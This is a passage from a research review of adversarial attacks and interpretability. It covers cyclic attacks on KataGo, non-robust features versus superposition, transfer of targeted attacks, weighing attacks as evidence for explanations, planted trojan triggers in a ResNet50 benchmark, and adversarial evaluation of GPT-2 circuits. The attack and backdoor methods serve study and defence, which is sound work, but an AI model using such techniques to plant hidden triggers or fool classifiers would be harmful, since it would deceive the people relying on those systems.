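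Training on rings failed to solve the problem, though not for lack of examples. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular kinds of dangerous ring without learning a general rule for when a ring is safe. The attacks that followed differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can defend against every version by capturing the inner group before the adversary captures the ring, but KataGo had to learn about new variations separately.

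The variations overlap somewhat. The adversary from the ninth round won 36% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, even though it had never trained against that version. So two programs trained on different sets of rings still shared some of the same weakness.

Tseng and colleagues propose two ideas that they did not test. One is to generate a wide range of attacks more efficiently, so that a defender could train on many more of them. The other is to train a program against a population of different opponents, which might discover traps that self-play misses.

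KataGo has since adopted transformers too. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in *Transformers are here* that KataGo's new design gives significantly stronger analysis with the same amount of search. The notice doesn't include results against cyclic attacks, and strength in normal games is a poor guide to how well a program resists them. Tseng and colleagues' transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it improved during training.

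## What do attacks reveal about how networks store features?

KataGo misjudges groups that form a ring, which is an easy fault to describe. Most adversarial examples for image classifiers can't be described so simply, and the changes that PGD makes look like noise. Researchers have proposed many explanations for why these changes work, and two of them concern the features that a network represents. One is that the noise contains patterns that people can't see but that do help to predict the label. The other is that networks store more features than they can keep separate, so an attacker can change one feature by slightly changing many others.

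### Useful patterns that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the case for invisible patterns. They treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0.$$

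It is robust if this is still true after the worst change that the perturbation budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A non-robust feature helps a network predict the label, but a small change to the input can make it misleading. Suppose every photograph of a cat contained a faint striped pattern with a contrast of +0.01, and every photograph of a dog had the same pattern at −0.01. A network could tell cats from dogs perfectly by the sign of the contrast, and ordinary training would not penalize it for doing so. An attacker could then reverse the sign by shifting the contrast by 0.02, and nobody would see the difference.

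To test whether networks use such patterns, the researchers built a training set in which almost nothing else indicated the label. They picked a new label for each CIFAR-10 training picture and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label. They saved the altered picture under the new label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

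In one version, the new labels were chosen at random. In the other, every class received the label of the next class in the list. A network that learned from the visible content in that second version would give each test picture the next class's label and get everything wrong. The table shows accuracy on the normal test pictures, where guessing would score 10%.

| New labels | Pictures altered to fool an ordinary network | Pictures altered to fool an adversarially trained network |
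|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 63.3% | 25.2% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 5.8% |

The new network in the first column was trained on pictures whose labels look wrong to any person, yet it learned to recognise dogs and cats in normal pictures. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in normal pictures of the labelled class.

The last column is a control. Small changes rarely fool an adversarially trained network, so the altered pictures contained few of the target's patterns. With shifted labels, the new network gave 65.5% of the test pictures the next class's label, which means it had learned from the visible content. Its score of 25.2% with random labels suggests that those pictures contained some visible traces of the target, so the shifted labels give the cleaner test.

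Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the fragile patterns. They started from unrelated pictures and altered them until an adversarially trained network's activations matched those for the original training pictures. An ordinary network trained on the altered pictures classified 85.4% of normal test pictures correctly, and 48.2% under an attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25. Under the same attack, ordinary training on the original pictures gave 4.5% accuracy and adversarial training gave 82.5%. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, but changing the data gave only about half the protection of adversarial training.

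### Attacks that exploit one network's quirks

These results show that many adversarial examples use patterns in the data, but they don't show that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and point to Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a new network learned almost nothing.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments. With ordinary attacks, a new network trained on the relabelled pictures labelled 62.0% of normal pictures correctly when the training labels were random and 33.4% when they were shifted. They then used Nakkiran's method, in which the attack must make one network give the wrong answer while a group of identically built and trained networks still gives the right one. Training on those pictures gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing.

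Crawford and colleagues call these non-transferring attacks adversarial bugs. They found that flipping, cropping or slightly rotating the picture also usually makes these attacks fail. After such changes, the network still gave the attacker's label to 95.1% of ordinary attacked pictures but only 3.9% of bugs. It returned to the correct label for 85.7% of the bugs.

To estimate how common bugs are, they showed each original picture and its attacked version to four other networks of the same design. They measured how much the networks' average answer changed and divided this by the typical difference between natural pictures of the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack barely changed the other networks' average answer. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1. The last column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method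 for finding weights that still work well when changed slightly.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

When attacks could change each pixel only very slightly, most of the successful ones exploited quirks of one network. At 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, almost none did. Sharpness-aware training reduced the share of attacks that exploited these quirks, but the smallest change that worked through patterns shared across networks stayed at about 0.013 per pixel, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. So there seem to be at least two kinds of weakness, and a defence can reduce one without affecting the other.

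However, the score doesn't show what the networks share. An attack could work on all of them because of patterns in the data or because they store features in a similar way.

### Features that share space

A layer with $m$ neurons can have at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. ResNet18 computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from a layer with 512 dimensions, so some of the directions for different classes must overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and a CLIP neuron that responds to both boats and cars may be an example.

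Let $a_i$ be the amount of feature $i$ present, and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. The layer's activations are $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. A network that reads feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ points along $v_j$ gets

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference, which is usually small because most features are absent from any one natural input. But an attacker can add a little of many features at once. If feature $j$ overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, and the attacker raises each of those by 0.05, the reading for $j$ rises by $100\times0.1\times0.05=0.5$ even though $a_j$ hasn't changed.

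### Deriving the best perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues studied interference in a task where the correct label can be computed exactly. Each input is a list of numbers, each number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. After an attack, the researchers can add up the evidence again to check whether the correct label has changed.

Their network has two linear layers:

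$$h=W_e x,\qquad z=W_d h.$$

The encoder $W_e$ compresses the input into a vector $h$ of $m$ numbers, fewer than the $k$ classes. The decoder $W_d$ computes one logit per class from $h$. Column $i$ of $W_e$, written $v_i$, is the direction in which input $i$ moves $h$. Row $c$ of $W_d$, written $w_c$, is the direction the network uses to compute the logit for class $c$.

Suppose the right answer is class $j$ and the attacker wants class $k$ to overtake it. Class $k$'s lead is

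$$z_k-z_j=(w_k-w_j)^\top W_e\,x.$$

Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the input changes the lead by

$$(w_k-w_j)^\top W_e\,\delta=g\cdot\delta,\qquad\text{where}\quad g=W_e^\top(w_k-w_j).$$

The original input has dropped out, so one direction is best for every input. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g\cdot\delta$ can't exceed the length of $g$ times the length of $\delta$, and it reaches that value only when the two point the same way. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the best perturbation is therefore

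$$\delta^*=\varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)}{\|W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)\|_2}.$$

Its entry for input $i$ is proportional to $v_i\cdot(w_k-w_j)$. If the classes' directions were all at right angles, the entry would be zero for every input except the evidence for $j$ and $k$. When directions overlap, the attacker also gains by changing the evidence for classes unrelated to either answer, and these changes look arbitrary to a person.

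### A worked example

For example, a network might store four classes in two dimensions, using the same direction to store and read each class. Class 1 is correct, and the attacker wants the network to answer class 2. The difference $w_2-w_1=(-1,1)$ has dot products of −1, 1, 1 and −1 with the four directions, so the best perturbation is some multiple of $(-1,1,1,-1)$. The table uses 0.06 times this vector.

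| Class | Direction | Evidence before | Logit before | Change | Evidence after | Logit after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.06 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 0.30 | −0.50 | +0.06 | 0.36 | −0.38 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.06 | 0.24 | −0.42 |

The first number in $h$ is the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3, and the second is the evidence for class 2 minus the evidence for class 4. The attack changes $h$ from $(0.5,\,0.3)$ to $(0.38,\,0.42)$. Class 1 still has the most evidence, 0.74 compared with 0.66 for class 2, but class 2 now has the highest logit.

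The attack raised class 2's lead by 0.24. Half of that came from changing the evidence for classes 1 and 2. The other half came from changing the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which affects the answer only because those classes share dimensions with classes 1 and 2.

With four dimensions and directions at right angles, each logit would equal its class's evidence. The same perturbation would leave class 1 ahead, 0.74 to 0.66. If the attacker used the whole budget on the evidence for classes 1 and 2, class 1 would still lead, about 0.715 to 0.685. A larger budget could reverse the order, but class 2 would then really have more evidence, so "class 2" would be the right answer.

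### Does the prediction hold in small networks?

PGD's perturbations closely match the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. The formula also predicts the perturbations from attacks that don't use the network's gradients, but less accurately. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.79 for an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs and 0.55 for Square Attack.

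Stevinson and colleagues then varied the compression. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The number of classes alone can't explain the drop, because a network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy.

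In another test, they kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes had no effect on the evidence for that class, as the formula predicts.

This is strong evidence that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. The labels follow an explicit rule, so the data are unlikely to contain the kind of invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. But because the task is so simple, it can't show how much superposition contributes to attacks on photographs.

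### Does it hold in image classifiers?

Stevinson and colleagues next inserted a narrow layer just before the logits of vision transformers and varied its width. Nobody can calculate the best perturbation for such a network, because the pixels first pass through many non-linear layers. The researchers therefore tested the weaker claim that the directions in the last layer predict how an attack affects classes that are neither the right answer nor the wrong one.

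For an attack from class $s$ to class $t$, the predicted effect on the logit of another class $c$ is $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$. They compared this with the effect of the actual pixel changes, estimated from the logit's gradient. In one attack that made a network label a truck as a car, the perturbation also pushed towards "ship" and away from "horse", as predicted.

On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the ten classes had two dimensions and 0.16 when they had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. ResNet-50 showed the same trend on CIFAR-10, with the correlation falling from 0.80 to 0.33. Its accuracy stayed between 94% and 97%, so the trend doesn't depend on a narrow layer reducing accuracy.

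Some of this correlation follows from arithmetic. With only two dimensions, two numbers determine how all ten logits change, so an attack cannot differ much from the prediction.

The researchers also found the effect without a narrow layer. Training with stronger weight decay made the network use fewer of its 384 dimensions. As the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

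Reducing the overlap changed the form of the attacks but hardly affected how often they worked. Between the narrowest and the widest layer, the average overlap between class directions in the CIFAR-10 transformers fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Normal accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the networks aren't vulnerable simply because they lack capacity. But removing most of the overlap from the last layer also didn't make a real classifier robust. The attacks may exploit overlapping features in earlier layers, or something else. Stevinson and colleagues accept that their experiments show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

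### Changing robustness to see what happens to superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They tested the link between the two in both directions, using a small network trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them.

Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by changing how often each feature appeared in the training data. Rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere, which lets the network store more of them in the same space. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Changing the feature frequency also changed the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the link between superposition and vulnerability rather than create it.

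They then held the data fixed and used adversarial training to make the networks more robust. These networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

Two results imply that vulnerability depends on how features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition. Vulnerability dropped sharply in networks that stored features in opposite pairs, like classes 1 and 3 in the worked example, and robust networks were often harder to attack than their level of superposition would suggest. Stevinson and colleagues' formula also implies that arrangement matters. In three-class networks with the same number of dimensions, an attack from class 1 to class 2 may leave class 3 unchanged or change it strongly, depending only on class 3's direction.

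The evidence from a real classifier is indirect, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in ResNet18 or measure it exactly. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the network. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the adversarially trained versions more accurately while using the same number of features at a time. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But adversarial training changes much else about a network, so there may be another explanation.

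They also counted the autoencoder features that were active in ResNet18's last stage. A normal picture activated 126 on average, and a PGD-attacked one activated 351. Interference would cause this increase, but so would a perturbation made of many small patterns from the data. The one-step fast gradient sign method barely changed the number.

### Can both accounts be right?

The relabelling experiment appears to support the explanation that attacks exploit patterns in the data, since a new network couldn't learn from meaningless interference. Gorton and Lewis suggest, however, that an attack that works through interference still activates real features, but in combinations that natural pictures don't contain. A new network trained on the attacked pictures could learn those features and then use them on normal pictures.

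Stevinson and colleagues disagree with Ilyas and colleagues mainly about why the patterns are fragile, and less about whether they exist. Ilyas and colleagues consider a pattern fragile because a small change to the pixels can reverse it. In Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the network's answer.

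To separate the accounts, researchers would need to train networks on the same photographs, each with a different amount of superposition in all its layers. If fragile patterns were the whole cause, the networks should be about equally vulnerable. Researchers can't yet run that test because they have no way to control superposition in a full classifier.

### Why attacks transfer at all

Both accounts explain why an attack built on one network can fool another. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. To test this, they trained five kinds of network on relabelled pictures made by attacking ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also, after ordinary training, the ones most often fooled by attacks built on ResNet-50, including output-targeted attacks. Five is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that transfer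 depends on shared patterns.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the way networks arrange their features affects how often attacks made on one network transfer to another. When inputs for different classes were present or absent independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged the seven classes differently in two dimensions, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When particular pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a fixed circular order, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

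The arrangements only have to match up to a rotation. Suppose a second network rotates every direction by the same matrix $Q$. Its best perturbation is then

$$(QW_e)^\top(Qw_k-Qw_j)=W_e^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_k-w_j)=W_e^\top(w_k-w_j),$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix for a rotation. The best input change is identical, although the two networks' activations look different.

An attacker who changes the activations directly doesn't have this advantage. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two networks that give the same answer to every input but whose internal representations differ by a random rotation. Any change to the input has the same effect on both. If an attacker adds the best internal change for one network to the activations of the other, it's as likely to help the right answer as to hurt it. In a layer with $H$ dimensions,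 the average size of its effect, as a share of the effect on the first network, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

For 512 dimensions, that is about 3.5%.

They found a similar difference when transferring attacks among ten ResNet18 networks they had trained from different random starts. Changes to the pixels transferred well from one network to another, while changes added to an internal layer transferred much less. Of the internal changes, those at the first layer transferred best. Someone who has found a useful feature direction in one network therefore needs to turn it into a change to the picture before trying it on another.

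### Why a chosen wrong answer transfers less well

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. In one set of tests, they built each attack on four convolutional networks and tried it on four transformers, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. The table shows success rates for a basic attack, which averages over the four source networks, and for More Bayesian Attack (MBA), which attacks many slightly different versions of them.

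| Network under attack | Basic, any wrong label | Basic, chosen label | MBA, any wrong label | MBA, chosen label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT | 32.2% | 0.0% | 53.7% | 14.8% |
| PiT | 52.6% | 0.6% | 60.7% | 27.1% |
| Visformer | 67.5% | 0.9% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| Swin | 65.3% | 0.9% | 82.1% | 52.3% |

The output-targeted attacks did worse even though they ran for 300 steps instead of 10. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the figures that count any wrong label may include mistakes the networks would have made without an attack. But the basic attack produced the chosen label about 99% of the time on three of its four source networks, so it worked on those networks but transferred poorly to the transformers.

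The four-class example shows how this can happen. Suppose a second network stores class 2 at (−1, 0) and class 3 at (0, 1), swapping their positions in the first network. It labels the original input correctly, with logits of 0.2, −0.2, 0 and 0. On the attacked input, the logits are 0.08, −0.08, 0.12 and −0.12, so it labels the input class 3. The attack has transferred as an untargeted attack, because the input has left class 1's region, but it has failed as an output-targeted one, because the new label is not class 2.

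An output-targeted attack generally works on a second network only if the chosen class scores higher than every other class there too, so any difference in how the two networks arrange those classes can make the attack fail. ImageNet has 998 classes besides the correct one and the target.

If interference explains this, output-targeted attacks should transfer best between networks that place the target and its neighbours in similar positions. Stevinson and colleagues used untargeted attacks in their transfer experiments, so they didn't test this prediction.

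If fragile patterns explain transfer, an output-targeted attack should transfer when its perturbation contains patterns of the target class that the second network also uses. Results in *LFAA* (Wang, Shi and Wang, 2023) fit this prediction. An attack similar to PGD, built on ResNet-50, produced the chosen label 98.4% of the time on that network but at most 0.4% of the time on five others. The paper attributes this to a lack of target-class content in the perturbations, which made the attack overfit to ResNet-50. The LFAA method trains an image generator on many pictures so that it learns the target class's textures. This method produced the chosen label on 80.1% of pictures for one of the five networks and 15.2% for another.

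But adding real content from the target class isn't enough to make networks give that label. In a simpler test, they replaced the fine detail of 1,000 photographs with that from a picture of a bull mastiff. Five networks mislabelled between 21% and 42% of the results, but labelled only 0.3% to 6.1% of all the results "bull mastiff".

MBA's advantage over the basic attack is consistent with both accounts. A perturbation that has to work on many versions of a network can't rely on the quirks of one, so it relies on what the versions share, which could be a pattern or an arrangement of features.

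Quirks of a single trained network probably can't explain the whole gap. Crawford and colleagues found almost no such quirks in successful attacks at half the budget that Wang, Ge and colleagues used. But their comparison networks all had the same design, so they would have counted a weakness common to every ResNet-50 as shared, even if a transformer didn't have it. Their images also had only ten possible labels instead of 1,000.

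Better attacks have narrowed the gap. L2T transforms the picture before computing each gradient. Using only ResNet-50 as its source, it made ViT produce the chosen label on 41.5% of pictures and Visformer on 93.6%. It succeeded 0.2% of the time on an adversarially trained network. Both accounts predict such a drop, because adversarial training should remove fragile patterns and, in small networks at least, reduces superposition.

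Success also depends on the target class. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) built output-targeted attacks on CLIP and tried them on seven CIFAR-100 classifiers. The attacks produced "bicycle" 93.6% of the time on average but "road" only 40.5%. The paper's explanation is that networks recognise some classes by robust features, such as colours or large, smooth shapes, which a small perturbation can't easily imitate. Success on a given class also varies between classifiers. The same attacks produced "road" 14.6% of the time on a ResNet and 93.1% on a vision transformer, so the classifiers must differ in which features they use for "road" or in how they store them.

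## Does a working attack prove the explanation behind it?

Researchers who design an attack from an explanation often treat the attack's success as evidence for the explanation, as Casper and colleagues did with their traffic-light attack. A wrong explanation would probably have led them to an object that didn't fool the network.

How much support the explanation gains depends on how likely the failure was without it. Let $H$ mean that the explanation is right and $F$ that the predicted failure occurs. Bayes' rule gives

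$$\frac{P(H\mid F)}{P(\text{not }H\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid H)}{P(F\mid\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}.$$

Suppose a researcher gives an explanation a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. The failure it predicts has an 80% chance of occurring if the explanation is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. Observing the failure multiplies the odds by 16, which makes the explanation 80% likely. But if the failure had a 40% chance of occurring even with a wrong explanation, observing it would only double the odds, which would make the explanation 33% likely.

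### Would the input have failed anyway?

Some inputs are so unusual, or so close to a tie between two answers, that almost any change will make the model fail, so an attack can succeed even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Researchers can check for this by building the same attack from randomly chosen components. In a test of misleading pictures designed from CLIP's neurons, random neurons almost never led to a picture that worked. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether a success rate of 20% supports the explanation.

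### Did the explanation find the attack, or did the search?

Most attacks in this field combine an explanation with a lot of searching and screening, which might have found the failure without the explanation. In the acronym study, a generic search found the failures, and the circuit only helped to explain them. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers can compare the attack with a generic search that uses the same number of attempts and computing power.

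*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, discusses AI agents that investigate other models. These agents can work entirely by trying prompts and observing the answers, and according to the review, current tools for reading a model's activations give them no clear advantage. If a generic search does as well as an attack based on an explanation, the explanation can still be true, but the attack's success is weak evidence for it.

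### How many attempts went unreported?

If an input has a 5% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of at least one failure. A paper that shows only the successful attempt makes a fairly ordinary event look surprising. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten pasted objects for most of their hand-designed attacks, though they reported this.

Barez and colleagues complain that papers on interpretability often present carefully selected examples and leave out negative results. Researchers can avoid this by writing down their predictions before testing them and reporting the result of every one. This also lets failed predictions count against the explanation. In the example above, if the model didn't fail as predicted, the explanation's probability would drop from 20% to about 5%.

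### Could another explanation predict the same failure?

Even a surprising prediction made in advance may follow from several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks so small that researchers could list every candidate explanation of their behaviour. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms could match the same network in causal tests.

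Ablating the component that the explanation blames can rule out some of the alternatives. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score for this, which for an attack becomes

$$1-\frac{\text{success rate after ablation}}{\text{success rate before ablation}}.$$

If an attack works 60% of the time, but only 12% after researchers switch off the suspected heads, the score is 0.8, because the success rate fell by 80%. They should then switch off random sets of the same number of heads. If that lowers the success rate only to 57%, a score of 0.05, the attack depends on the suspected heads in particular. A low score for the suspected heads is harder to interpret, because other components may take over their role, as happened when researchers switched off GPT-2's name-mover heads.

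In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found a case where correct predictions suggested the wrong cause. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, like `(())`, so a model could learn either to count the brackets or to check the nesting. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as `())(`, for which the two rules give different answers.

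Using only the ordinary strings, Li and colleagues identified attention heads that tracked whether closing brackets outnumbered opening ones at each point in a string. Models with these heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, but ablation showed that some types of these heads were suppressing the rule rather than carrying it out.

Without knowing the cause, someone can still use a prediction like this to find inputs the model will get wrong, but not to repair the model, because removing those heads would have the opposite of the intended effect. Knowing the cause may also help with prediction. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) used features that affected a model's answers on familiar inputs to predict whether it would be right on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues report that these features predicted errors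 better than features with no causal role.

### Planting faults to check the diagnosis

Researchers usually can't check a diagnosis of a natural fault, because nobody knows the fault's true cause. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting faults themselves. They trained a ResNet50 for two more passes through ImageNet, with a few pictures altered or relabelled, so that a chosen trigger would produce a chosen wrong label. The network had 12 of these planted faults, called trojans, four of each type below.

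| Type | Examples of triggers | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---:|
| Patch | A pasted smiley face or strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole picture redrawn to resemble elephant skin or wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork or doughnut that was already in the picture | 31–43% |

The researchers then tested nine methods, including SNAFUE, that generate or select pictures to show what a network associates with a label. Each method produced ten pictures per trojan. For each method, a separate group of 100 people looked at the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. Another group of 100 saw the pictures from all nine methods together, for a total of 1,000 participants.

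With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, only about 42% recognised it. No method worked for the style trojans. Pictures made to activate neurons inside the network helped people less than pictures made to activate the target label directly, so examining more of the internals didn't necessarily improve the diagnosis.

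Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the network's answer. The task was easier for these methods because the researchers gave them pictures that already contained the trigger, but most still struggled to beat a simple program that finds edges.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a contest based on this benchmark. One entry beat the 49% record. Entrants could also use any method to identify the secret triggers of four natural-feature trojans, and five teams submitted guesses.

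| Secret trigger | Wrong label | How often the trigger worked | Teams that found it | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 | – |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 | Barrel, basket |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 | White dog |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

Two teams found all four. Some of the wrong guesses may have been real associations other than the planted ones. For example, a network trained on ImageNet could easily associate boxing gloves with punching bags.

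### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

The natural-feature trojans come closest to real faults. A network learns to label pictures containing forks as cicadas in much the same way as it might learn to associate forks with food. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planting a trojan usually creates a strong association, which may make the trojan much easier to find than a real fault. The competition report calls the test a "basic sanity check".

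When researchers plant a fault, they also have a copy of the network without it, which they never have with a natural fault. One of the two teams that found every secret trigger used *TextCAVs* (2024), a method that converts words into directions in the network's activations and measures how strongly each direction affects the score for a label. To automate the search, the team looked for words that affected the trojaned network but not an ordinary ImageNet network. The other team also compared the two networks. If the fault were natural, the comparison network might have learned it too, from the same photographs.

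Researchers can also fix the answers in advance without planting anything. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose a competition in which entrants predict whether a language model that has solved a mathematical problem will still be right after a particular kind of change to the problem. The organisers write each problem as a template, for example with the side lengths of a triangle left open, and a short program calculates the right answer for any new values. This lets them test the model on many variants and compare the results with the predictions. The final test uses 30 unpublished problems.

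In early trials on one model, a classifier using the model's activations predicted the outcome correctly 58% of the time, and one using signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned scored 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The weaknesses were natural, but neither method required knowing what caused them. A correct prediction in this competition would therefore show that a model's internals contain a warning sign, but not that anyone understands the fault.

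### Searching for inputs that contradict a circuit

Researchers can attack the explanation itself by looking for inputs on which a proposed circuit and the full model behave differently. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three published circuits. The first is the 26-head circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to decide whether Mary or John receives a drink. The second predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. The third completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year.

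To run a circuit alone, they replaced the contribution of everything outside it with activity recorded from another input. They combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacements, which gave a million pairs for each circuit. For each pair, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D=\sum_t M(t)\,\log\frac{M(t)}{C(t)},$$

where $M(t)$ and $C(t)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token $t$. It is zero when they agree exactly. If the model is certain of one token, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that token a probability of about 0.6%.

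| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for the names circuit often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. In seven of the ten worst cases for the documentation circuit, the replacement activity came from one function with a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the actual input didn't contain it.

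The years circuit did better. Its top prediction matched the model's even in the ten worst cases, which had a simple explanation. For example, when the starting year ends in 94, only a few two-digit numbers are higher, so replacement activity from a sentence with an early year changes the probabilities greatly.

This test was stricter than the ones the circuits had originally passed. In the original names data, for example, the replacement sentence kept the input's object and place and changed only the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed everything to differ, which probably explains some of the divergence.

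#### Do circuits make the model's mistakes?

A circuit meant to explain a model's behaviour should also be wrong when the model is wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* for four circuits on the names task, the hand-built one and three found by automatic methods. The circuits chose the same name as GPT-2 Small on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. There were only two possible names, so on the rest of the prompts the model got wrong, the circuits gave the right answer.

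The hand-built circuit reproduced about 96% of the right name's average lead, but only 15% of the errors. The model rarely makes mistakes on this task, so missing most of them has little effect on the average. The circuit had correctly predicted that repeating both names would cause errors, so an explanation can predict one kind of failure and still miss most of a model's ordinary mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues considered whether errors are harder to reproduce only because the model is often close to a tie when it makes one. They compared errors with correct answers that had equally narrow leads. This removed the gap in agreement between correct answers and errors on some multiple-choice science questions. For one small circuit in Llama 3.1, agreement was 80.0% on all correct answers, 46.7% on those with narrow leads, and 54.9% on errors. The gap remained on the names task.

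They then searched for attention heads that the hand-built circuit had wrongly left out. On 26,000 new prompts, the model made 225 errors, and the original circuit reproduced 32 of them. A version with 63 additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, reproduced 169. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding equal numbers of random heads helped less, as did shifting the scores towards the wrong name by a fixed amount.

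The fixed shift is a useful control because it requires no understanding of the model. In another experiment, the researchers changed the replacement activity outside a circuit to averages taken from the model's errors. This reproduced more errors, but the fixed shift reproduced at least as many. They conclude that a good explanation has to reproduce a model's particular errors, but that reproducing them isn't enough to prove the explanation.

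### How researchers judge the evidence now

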